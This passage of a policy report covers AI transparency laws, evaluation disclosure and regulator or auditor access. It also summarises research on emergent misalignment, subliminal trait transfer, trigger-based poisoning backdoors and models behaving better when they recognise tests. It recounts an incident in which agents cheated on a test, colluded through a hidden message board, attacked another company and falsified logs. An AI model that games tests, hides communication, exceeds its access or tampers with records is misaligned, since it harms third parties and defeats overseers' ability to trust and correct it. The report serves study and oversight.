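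These scores measure how well a provider filled in the form, not how much a reader learns. The image model Bria scored 87% and 95% partly because it was trained only on licensed data, about which the form requires very little information.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before those powers began and more than seven months after the model's release.

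OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) is more informative. It puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens and names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Anyone can look up a site in Common Crawl's index, but finding it there doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on it, because the company filtered the data first.

Readers can also check the answers for consistency. A provider must name any public dataset that counts as large, meaning it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type. OpenAI used public datasets of images, audio and video but named none. If none exceeded 3%, OpenAI must have used at least 34 datasets of each type. Either it used many small datasets or its list is incomplete. OpenAI also dates its web crawling from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. In its California statement,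 it says it began collecting data in about 2018. There may be an innocent explanation, such as older data from a contractor, but neither document gives one.

xAI now calls itself SpacexAI. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) reveals more than its California disclosure: the training data included posts from X, and an update called Grok 4.6 learned from anonymised records of how people work in the coding tool Cursor. But where the form asks for large public datasets, the company refers to "publicly available sources from the Internet". And where the form requires a list of domain names, neither company provides one. OpenAI gives categories such as "region-specific portals", and SpacexAI gives similar categories and mentions X.

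### Bills that reach individual works

Two American bills would let copyright owners find out whether particular works were used for training. One of them, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), would require developers to document the copyrighted works they trained on. The version introduced in February 2025 would let an owner sue a developer who failed to notify them or give them a list, for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater.

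The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that nobody could comply with California's AB 412. Its article, republished by Techdirt as *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), explains that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works to check against, and that owners can register some works, such as proprietary code, without showing them to the public. This is a strong objection to a duty to identify every work in advance, but a weaker one to a duty to search the data when an owner provides a copy of the work. OpenAI opposes that duty too. Its representative told California lawmakers not to require developers to tell owners whether their works are in the training data, Wu reported in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025).

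AB 412 was before the state senate in June 2026. Legislators had until the end of August to pass it, and it is unclear whether they did.

The federal TRAIN Act would avoid the need for a full list. A copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on her work could get a subpoena from a court clerk without first filing a lawsuit. The developer would have to hand over copies of the works it used, or records that identify them. If it refused, courts would presume it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. Senators reintroduced the bill in July 2025 and House members introduced their own version in January 2026, but neither chamber had passed it by then.

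A search of the training data can give the wrong answer even when it is done in good faith. Shen and colleagues point out that searching for exact phrases misses translations, paraphrases and copies with typos. It is also possible to conclude wrongly that a passage was in the training data, because language models can sometimes complete a passage word for word without having trained on it.

### Three gaps

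Shen and colleagues argue that data transparency laws fail in three ways. There is a specification gap when the disclosures a law requires don't match its aims, an enforcement gap when no one can fully enforce or verify those requirements, and an outcome gap when accurate disclosures don't change how anyone behaves.

AB 2013 has a clear specification gap. Supporters hoped the law would help people make informed choices, help creators protect their work, and reduce bias. But a creator needs to know whether her own work is in the data. Someone checking for bias needs at least a large random sample of the data. Shen and colleagues add that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, since developers can correct for skewed data in training. The European form has the same gap, though a list of domain names would narrow it.

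AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, so the state would probably have to use its Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Admitting where training data came from could cost a developer far more, because it may help copyright owners sue. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. The date on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 summary suggests that penalties in Europe do get developers to publish documents, though those documents don't yet include the domain names.

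Checking whether a published statement is true is harder. Shen and colleagues compare such statements to nutrition labels. In 1994, American regulators sampled foods and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. A laboratory can measure vitamins, but nobody can work out from querying a chat model how many tokens it trained on or whether the people in its data consented. The AI Office will check that providers have filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether they used particular works.

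These laws have applied too briefly for us to judge the outcome gap, but one of the paper's examples already seems relevant. After the United States required labels to declare sesame, more products listed it, because companies face less risk from over-reporting than from leaving it out. The label "may include personal information" works in much the same way. A developer loses nothing by putting it on every model, and customers who want to avoid such models have no alternative.

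### Faults that the data exposes

Copyright and privacy are the main reasons for these laws, but training data can also reveal why a model goes wrong. In Rotterdam, the accidentally released records showed how few young people were in the fraud model's training data. If the lender's training file recorded some debts in euros and others in thousands of euros, anyone who sorted the debt column would see the error, but a description such as "50,000 past applications" would not reveal it.

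An index of the training data can be enough if the tester knows what to look for. LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators, consists of about five billion web links with captions. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory compared images from those links with databases of known child sexual abuse material. He and the organisations that checked his results confirmed more than 1,000 matches. LAION withdrew the dataset and, in 2024, released a cleaned version. If LAION had published only a description of its sources, Thiel couldn't have run the comparison.

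Misalignment is more difficult, because data can change a model's behaviour without containing anything that resembles the behaviour.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 short coding exercises. In each, a user asked for help and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. The team had removed comments and variable names that hinted at the flaws. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

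In control experiments, neither training on 6,000 secure answers nor training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class had this effect. The insecure code was practically the same as in the original experiment, so the harm seems to come from what the training examples imply about the assistant writing the code. In another version, the model was trained to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request. Afterwards it was misaligned almost only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found the model normal.

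A developer could truthfully describe both the harmful dataset and the harmless ones as "6,000 synthetic coding exercises". If the developer released the full data, a standard security scanner would flag the flawed code, and anyone reading the requests could see whether they had asked for it. But before this research, few people would have expected the flaws to affect anything except the code the model wrote.

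### Traits carried by numbers

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which even the full training data shows no visible sign of the preference a model learns from it. The researchers instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers, discarding any reply that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

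Misalignment spread in the same way. The team used a teacher that training on insecure code had made misaligned, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. Students trained on the filtered output gave misaligned answers in up to about 10% of cases, compared with less than 1% for control students.

The effect depended on teacher and student starting from the same or closely matched weights, and mostly disappeared when they came from different model families. The paper includes a proof for a simplified case. If the two start out identical and the teacher has changed slightly, one small step of imitating the teacher, on any inputs, can't move the student away from the teacher's change and will usually move it closer. In the toy loan formula, each weight has its own input, so imitating a teacher's scores for people in unflagged postcodes would teach the student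 nothing about the postcode flag. But a language model uses many of the same weights for numbers and for owls, so imitating a teacher's numbers can also change how the student responds about owls.

Reading the lists doesn't reveal the trait, and language models asked to detect it there also failed. An inspector needs to know which model wrote the data, and the European form includes a useful question about this. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, along with unnamed internal and third-party models. From this, an outsider knows which models to test for unwanted traits, but not whether those models had any or passed them on.

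### A few hundred poisoned documents

An outsider can also plant data deliberately. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested an assumption common among researchers, that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

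At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, but 100 did not work reliably. The largest model needed no more than the smallest, although it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and the largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading ones. If 250 documents also worked on a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, only about one token in 24 million would be poisoned.

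No summary would mention these poisoned documents, because the developer wouldn't know about them. The attacker could put them on obscure websites that would never appear in a list of the top 10% of domains. Someone with the full data could find them with a simple text search if they knew the trigger. If they didn't, a search for gibberish might still work in this case, but it would miss fluent documents that taught the model a subtler habit.

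### Tracing an output back to the data

The strongest test of a suspicious batch of data is to retrain the model without it and see whether the behaviour goes away. Training on 6,000 coding exercises is cheap, but very few outsiders could afford to repeat the whole training of a large model. The data can still be useful to people who can't retrain the model. In an exercise Anthropic ran in 2025, the teams that uncovered a model's hidden objective all had its training data.

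A few fully open models have tools that speed up the search. OLMoTrace, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches trillions of tokens of training data for long word-for-word matches with an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models. It returns the matching documents within seconds. A user who gets a strange claim from the model can check whether the same sentence appeared on a web page in the training data.

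A match doesn't prove that the page caused the answer, since the model may have learned the same thing from many other pages. Influence functions, which take more computation, are meant to measure causes by estimating how an output would change if a given document counted for more in training. A word-for-word search would not help explain the student model's preference for owls, because the data that produced it contained only numbers.

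## Publishing evaluation results

Evaluation results measure how a model behaves on chosen tests. People can understand "95% accurate" without reading code or weights, but the model may still have a serious fault that the figure doesn't show.

Suppose a lender publishes the overall accuracy of a loan model that is right about 97% of applicants from ordinary postcodes but only 57% of those from flagged postcodes, who make up 5% of the total. The overall accuracy is 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 57% = 95%. Out of 10,000 applicants, the model is wrong about 285 of the 9,500 from ordinary postcodes and 215 of the 500 from flagged ones, so applicants from flagged postcodes account for 43% of the errors.

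Publishing the accuracy for each group would reveal this, if the test is large enough. A test of 1,000 applications would include only about 50 from flagged postcodes, and a result of 57% on 50 cases is compatible with a true accuracy from about 43% to 71%.

The figure also depends on what the lender counts as a correct answer. If the correct answer is whatever its loan officers decided, a model that reproduces their prejudice is scored as correct for doing so. If it is whether the borrower repaid, the lender can test the model only on people who got a loan, since nobody knows whether the others would have repaid. The figure may also describe an earlier version of the model, or be the best result from several tests that the lender ran itself.

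### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

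The main measurement is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Some disparities appear only in the combinations. Suppose four groups of equal size apply, and a tool selects 30% of black men, 10% of black women, 10% of white men and 30% of white women. Men and women each have a selection rate of 20%, and so do black and white applicants, so the ratios by sex and by race are both 1.0. The ratio for black women is 0.33, because their selection rate of 10% is a third of the highest rate, 30%.

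An impact ratio doesn't measure accuracy, and a tool that picked people at random would score close to 1.0. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't cover age or disability. An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Some employers can rely on an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool, so the published ratio may not describe their own applicants.

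Few employers have published anything. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because the city's rules only cover a tool if it largely decides the outcome, for example by counting for more than any other criterion. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool is covered. An employer with a bad ratio has good reason to decide that its tool isn't, since the fine for a first violation is at most $500 and a published ratio could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit.

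The city has done little to check whether companies comply. The agency that enforces the law relied mostly on complaints and had received two in two years, according to an audit the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

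### The sepsis alarm

Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic health records, to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model in its documentation. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who gets sepsis than to one who doesn't, so random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5.

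In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model, a test on patients from outside the developer's own data. They compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 6,971 of the stays. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis (67%), and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had it.

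Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. Epic had relied partly on billing codes, which record what a hospital charged for, whereas Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. Both sets of figures may therefore have been correct, but a hospital that bought the model because of the 0.83 figure would have been badly misled about how well it would work on its own wards.

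The timing of the scores matters too. A later study at the same hospital found that the model's scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the usual test for a suspected infection, were little better than chance. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from patients whose doctors already suspected that something was wrong.

Neither study needed the code or the weights to find this performance error, but both needed the patients' outcomes, which a hospital has and most outsiders don't.

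Since January 2025, a federal rule has required developers of certified health record software to show users the "source attributes" of the predictive tools they supply. The 31 attributes include each tool's intended use, the data used to develop it, and its accuracy and fairness on both the developer's data and outside data. A developer may mark the outside results as unavailable, but even that mark on a sepsis model would have prompted a hospital to ask why no one else had tested it. Developers must show the attributes to the hospitals and clinicians who use the software, but don't have to show them to the public.

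In December 2025 the health department proposed removing the requirement as part of a deregulation package. It is unclear whether the department has finalized the change.

### Safety reports from the largest developers

The laws on the most capable AI models mainly address catastrophes. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have been enacted, and H.R. 8094, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, is a bill in the US House of Representatives.

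| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | H.R. 8094 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same developers | Providers of models with over 10 million monthly users or downloads, training above 10²⁶ operations, or high performance at seriously risky tasks |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | None |
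| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Existing penalties for breaking consumer protection rules |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Enacted | Referred to committee in March 2026 |

The website AI Law Tracker gives 1 January 2027 as the date the RAISE Act takes effect.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't prescribe any tests or require the developer to involve outsiders.

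Because developers must follow their own frameworks, outsiders can check a developer's published evaluation results against its framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI hadn't put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Outsiders couldn't have raised the question without both documents. However, a developer can make violations less likely by promising less in its framework.

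SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, which keeps the individual reports confidential. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and a person is injured or killed
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
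- a developer loses control of a model, and a person is injured or killed
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this

This definition left out the best-known incident of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in injured no one and did far less than a billion dollars of damage, and the fourth category covers a model deceiving its developer, not attacking another company. The public information about it comes largely from the companies' statements and an outside investigation.

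A near miss like this is probably more useful to outsiders than most of what the law covers, because it can reveal a dangerous tendency before anyone is hurt. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for the same reason.

### Two bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 8094, echoes SB 53 but would reach many more subjects, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Its official title says it would give the public information about "the training data and algorithms" behind large models, but none of the eight items it lists for disclosure is an algorithm. The items include a summary of the data sources, the model's known limitations, the computing power used and the results of tests. The sponsor, Don Beyer, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026)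 that he didn't want companies to give away "their secret sauce, their algorithm, their math", but he did want some insight into how they train and test their models.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would write the detailed rules within a year. Developers would have to disclose how their models score on public or industry-standard benchmarks, regardless of whether the testing was "self-driven or through audit". The bill names twelve areas, including medical questions, weapons, elections, hiring and loans.

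"Self-driven" means that a developer could run every test itself. Public benchmarks make results comparable, but their questions often end up in training data, so a model may score well by reproducing memorised answers. The bill would require developers to disclose the demographic make-up of the training data but not results by demographic group, so the 57% in the loan example could go unreported. On misalignment, developers would have to describe their efforts to make a model follow a behaviour specification, but they wouldn't have to measure how often it fails to, which is what Rhodes and Singer measured.

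The bill's most useful provision may be that the FTC would collect the disclosures on one website in machine-readable form, so that researchers could compare developers and notice when a result disappeared from one version to the next. Developers could redact material for security, public safety or compliance with federal law, but they would have to justify each redaction. The bill doesn't list trade secrecy as a reason, whereas SB 53 allows developers to redact trade secrets. Fully open-source models would be exempt, but the bill doesn't define "fully open-source", so the dispute over the Open Source AI Definition would move to the FTC.

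Some critics expect the disclosures to lead to lawsuits. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, told Bloomberg Government that the bill seemed more about creating "further avenues for litigation" than about transparency. Lawsuits are a likely effect, particularly over training data and copyright, but it is less clear why publishing a benchmark score would lead to one.

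According to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094*, the bill had three cosponsors by June 2026, none of them on the committee that has to consider it.

Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, two Democrats and two Republicans, introduced a similar proposal in late September 2026. Britt's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, calls it the AI Systems Transparency Act. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC would enforce disclosure duties on "certain AI companies". The required disclosures would cover subjects including user data, safety safeguards and risks, according to *Sen. Britt backs bipartisan AI transparency legislation* (Walter, 2026).

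The four senators had already asked for much of this in a December 2025 letter to eight AI companies about system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models to describe their tests and safeguards. The senators called these reports "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models" and requested timely, consistent disclosures (Office of Senator Katie Britt, *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies*, 2025).

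It is unclear whether the Senate bill has advanced since September. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. The mood wasn't promising in September, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Some supporters of transparency now consider it insufficient. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) endorsed H.R. 8094 in the spring. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other organisations argued that transparency would remain inadequate without binding safety standards, and that audits must be mandatory and independent.

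### What developers choose to publish

No federal law requires developers to publish evaluation results, so most published results are voluntary. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, their models and the effects of those models. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues found that the average had fallen from 58 to about 40 in a year, partly because they had made some of the criteria stricter. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Like the scores for the European data summaries, these scores measure whether a company disclosed something, so a company that published bad results could still score well.

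Developers can also choose which version of a model to test. In April 2025, Meta promoted its new Llama 4 Maverick model by citing a second-place ranking on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The entry was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked around 32nd on the same leaderboard.

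*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the same leaderboard before the release. Testing many variants and publishing only the best score inflates the result even if nobody cheats. If 27 equally good variants are scored with some random error, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above the true value. Readers therefore need to know how many variants were tested to interpret the published score.

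### Models that recognise a test

Tests can only find misalignment that someone thought to look for. A developer that fine-tuned a model on the 6,000 insecure coding exercises from *Emergent Misalignment* and tested only its coding would have found that the model wrote insecure code, but missed its remarks about enslaving humans.

A model may also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models identified tests more accurately when the transcript showed an agent carrying out a task than when it showed a chat, which is a concern because agents can do more damage.

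Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations and of tests it doesn't recognise, but in only 1% of tests it does recognise. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. If a later version recognises 99% of tests, the rate falls to about 1.1%. The developer could truthfully report a large improvement even though the model's behaviour in real use hadn't changed.

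Evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. They found that models took fewer of these actions when their written reasoning showed awareness of a test. Their experiments indicated that this awareness was a cause of the difference.

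Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. The model may have recognised tests more often than that, since it can do so without mentioning it. In an experiment that required access to the weights, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition, and misbehaviour rose somewhat in some cases.

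By February 2026 the problem was affecting what evaluators were willing to publish. Apollo tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no flagrant misalignment. But the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo didn't think the results were much evidence either way. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment, and Anthropic reported this in the model's system card.

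## Access for regulators, courts and auditors, and how they verify what they are given

Anthropic let Apollo test Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it to the public. Regulators and courts can often demand access that the public doesn't have, while private auditors usually need the company's consent. A company can show any of them material it would never publish, such as training data full of personal records, because they have to keep it confidential. Everyone else has to rely on what the recipients are allowed to report.

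*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the level of access each group usually has. A company's own teams have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have something between the two. Independent researchers and users have only black-box access.

### What the EU AI Act lets regulators see

For a high-risk system, regulators start with the technical documentation, which the provider must write before selling the system and keep for ten years. It covers the system's general logic, what the designers chose to optimise, where the training data came from, and signed and dated test reports. National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that enforce product rules, get full access to these documents. They can also see the training and test data where their work requires it, remotely if necessary.

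Under Article 74(13), an authority can get source code only as a last resort. It must give reasons for the request and need the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act, and its tests and checks based on the data and documents must "have been exhausted or proved insufficient". For the toy loan model, an authority would rarely meet these conditions, because it could find the postcode penalty by running the model on test applications.

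Article 74(13) mentions only source code, which usually doesn't contain a learned model's decision rule. The Act's provisions on the outside bodies that certify some systems before sale do mention trained models and their parameters, again as a last resort. A provider could therefore argue that market surveillance authorities have no right to the weights. An authority could reply that the EU's general market surveillance regulation already lets it demand access to embedded software. There is time to settle this, since the rules for the listed high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

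For general-purpose models, the regulator is the European Commission's AI Office. It can demand documents and discuss the provider's internal tests. Article 92 then lets it evaluate the model itself, either to check compliance when the documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets a program send inputs to the model and receive its outputs, so it normally provides black-box access. The other "technical means" could include running experiments on the weights at the provider's offices, although the Act doesn't mention weights here either. A provider that refuses access risks the same fines as one that fails to publish a summary of its training data.

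### Researchers, Chinese regulators and American courts

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators can require these companies to explain how their recommender systems work and how the systems were tested. Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for non-public data to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. A national regulator checks that applicants belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. The platform can ask the regulator to amend a request if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or confidential information. The researchers must publish their results free of charge.

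A separate rule gives researchers bulk access to data that is already public on a platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for obstructing that access.

Since March 2022, China has required companies to file certain algorithms with its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. Companies must file within ten working days of launching a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. A public registry lists each algorithm's name, its operator and a short description of its purpose and workings, but only the regulator receives the company's self-assessment. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) describes a filing manual under which companies also submit details of the training data, including whether the system uses biometric information.

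Public chatbots in China also need a filing, and a 2024 technical standard sets out how to test them. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Much of the content the standard counts as unacceptable is political. The regulator receives evaluation results that the public never sees, but they mostly measure whether a model's answers comply with the state's content rules.

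American courts usually let the other side's experts inspect confidential material under a protective order, which restricts who may see it and what they may copy. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, the newspaper's lawyers searched the training data on machines that OpenAI had set up. In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased search results from one of these machines. They recovered much of the data but not the folder structure or file names, so the lawyers had to repeat a week's work. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, but it shows that anyone who inspects material on a company's machines depends on the company to preserve the evidence.

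### Three proposals in Congress

Three major proposals in Congress would give the federal government its own access to advanced models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its evaluators would have none to test against. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A developer that withheld something the regulator wanted to see would presumably risk its launch, which is a stronger incentive than most fines. But this requirement wouldn't by itself cover a model that the developer uses only internally. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could in principle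 see such models.

None of the three was law as of 4 December 2026. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, to investigate. No inspectors came under legal authority. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes METR's work as the only external investigation of the breach. Three researchers, one of them on contract from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices to work on seven questions agreed in advance. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security damage.

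METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the agents' attack on another company to a hacking test that mistakenly included some impossible tasks. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be isolated from one another but found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The investigators learned this from records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, since a test score could have shown the cheating but not the reason for the attack.

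OpenAI chose which records the investigators received. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of intrusion. That search could miss agents that had only planned or cheated. After METR pointed this out, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for the message board's address. The investigators then picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. The check was possible because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, so a message with no matching transcript would reveal a gap in the dataset.

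Establishing that the records were genuine was harder. Auditors normally worry that the company has tampered with the evidence, but here the models might also have tampered with it. OpenAI attested that it hadn't redacted the transcripts. But the agents had studied how to falsify their own logs, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, obvious falsifications. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had also gained administrator rights over the computers that hosted it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had significantly altered the board, but couldn't rule it out.

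Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access. The same model accounted for about 5% of the attackers. The investigators didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have.

The other 95% or so were instances of an unreleased research model. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident, so the investigators couldn't query it or test what would make it attack again.

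OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, and it allowed no more than thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR could state whether important information was missing, and reported that none was, except where noted in the text. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about discouraging invitations.

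### Assessors inside the companies

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised longer-term access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The evaluators are meant to see material that Anthropic considers too sensitive to publish, and to share their conclusions. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto the team's reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez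 Anthropic* (2026).

This is an improvement on the earlier terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions.

Wider access can also mean more redactions. In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states METR's main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was able to publish a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn different conclusions from it, and readers can't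 judge this for themselves.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, said in its own announcement that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

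The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It also includes further terms that Apollo has announced.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
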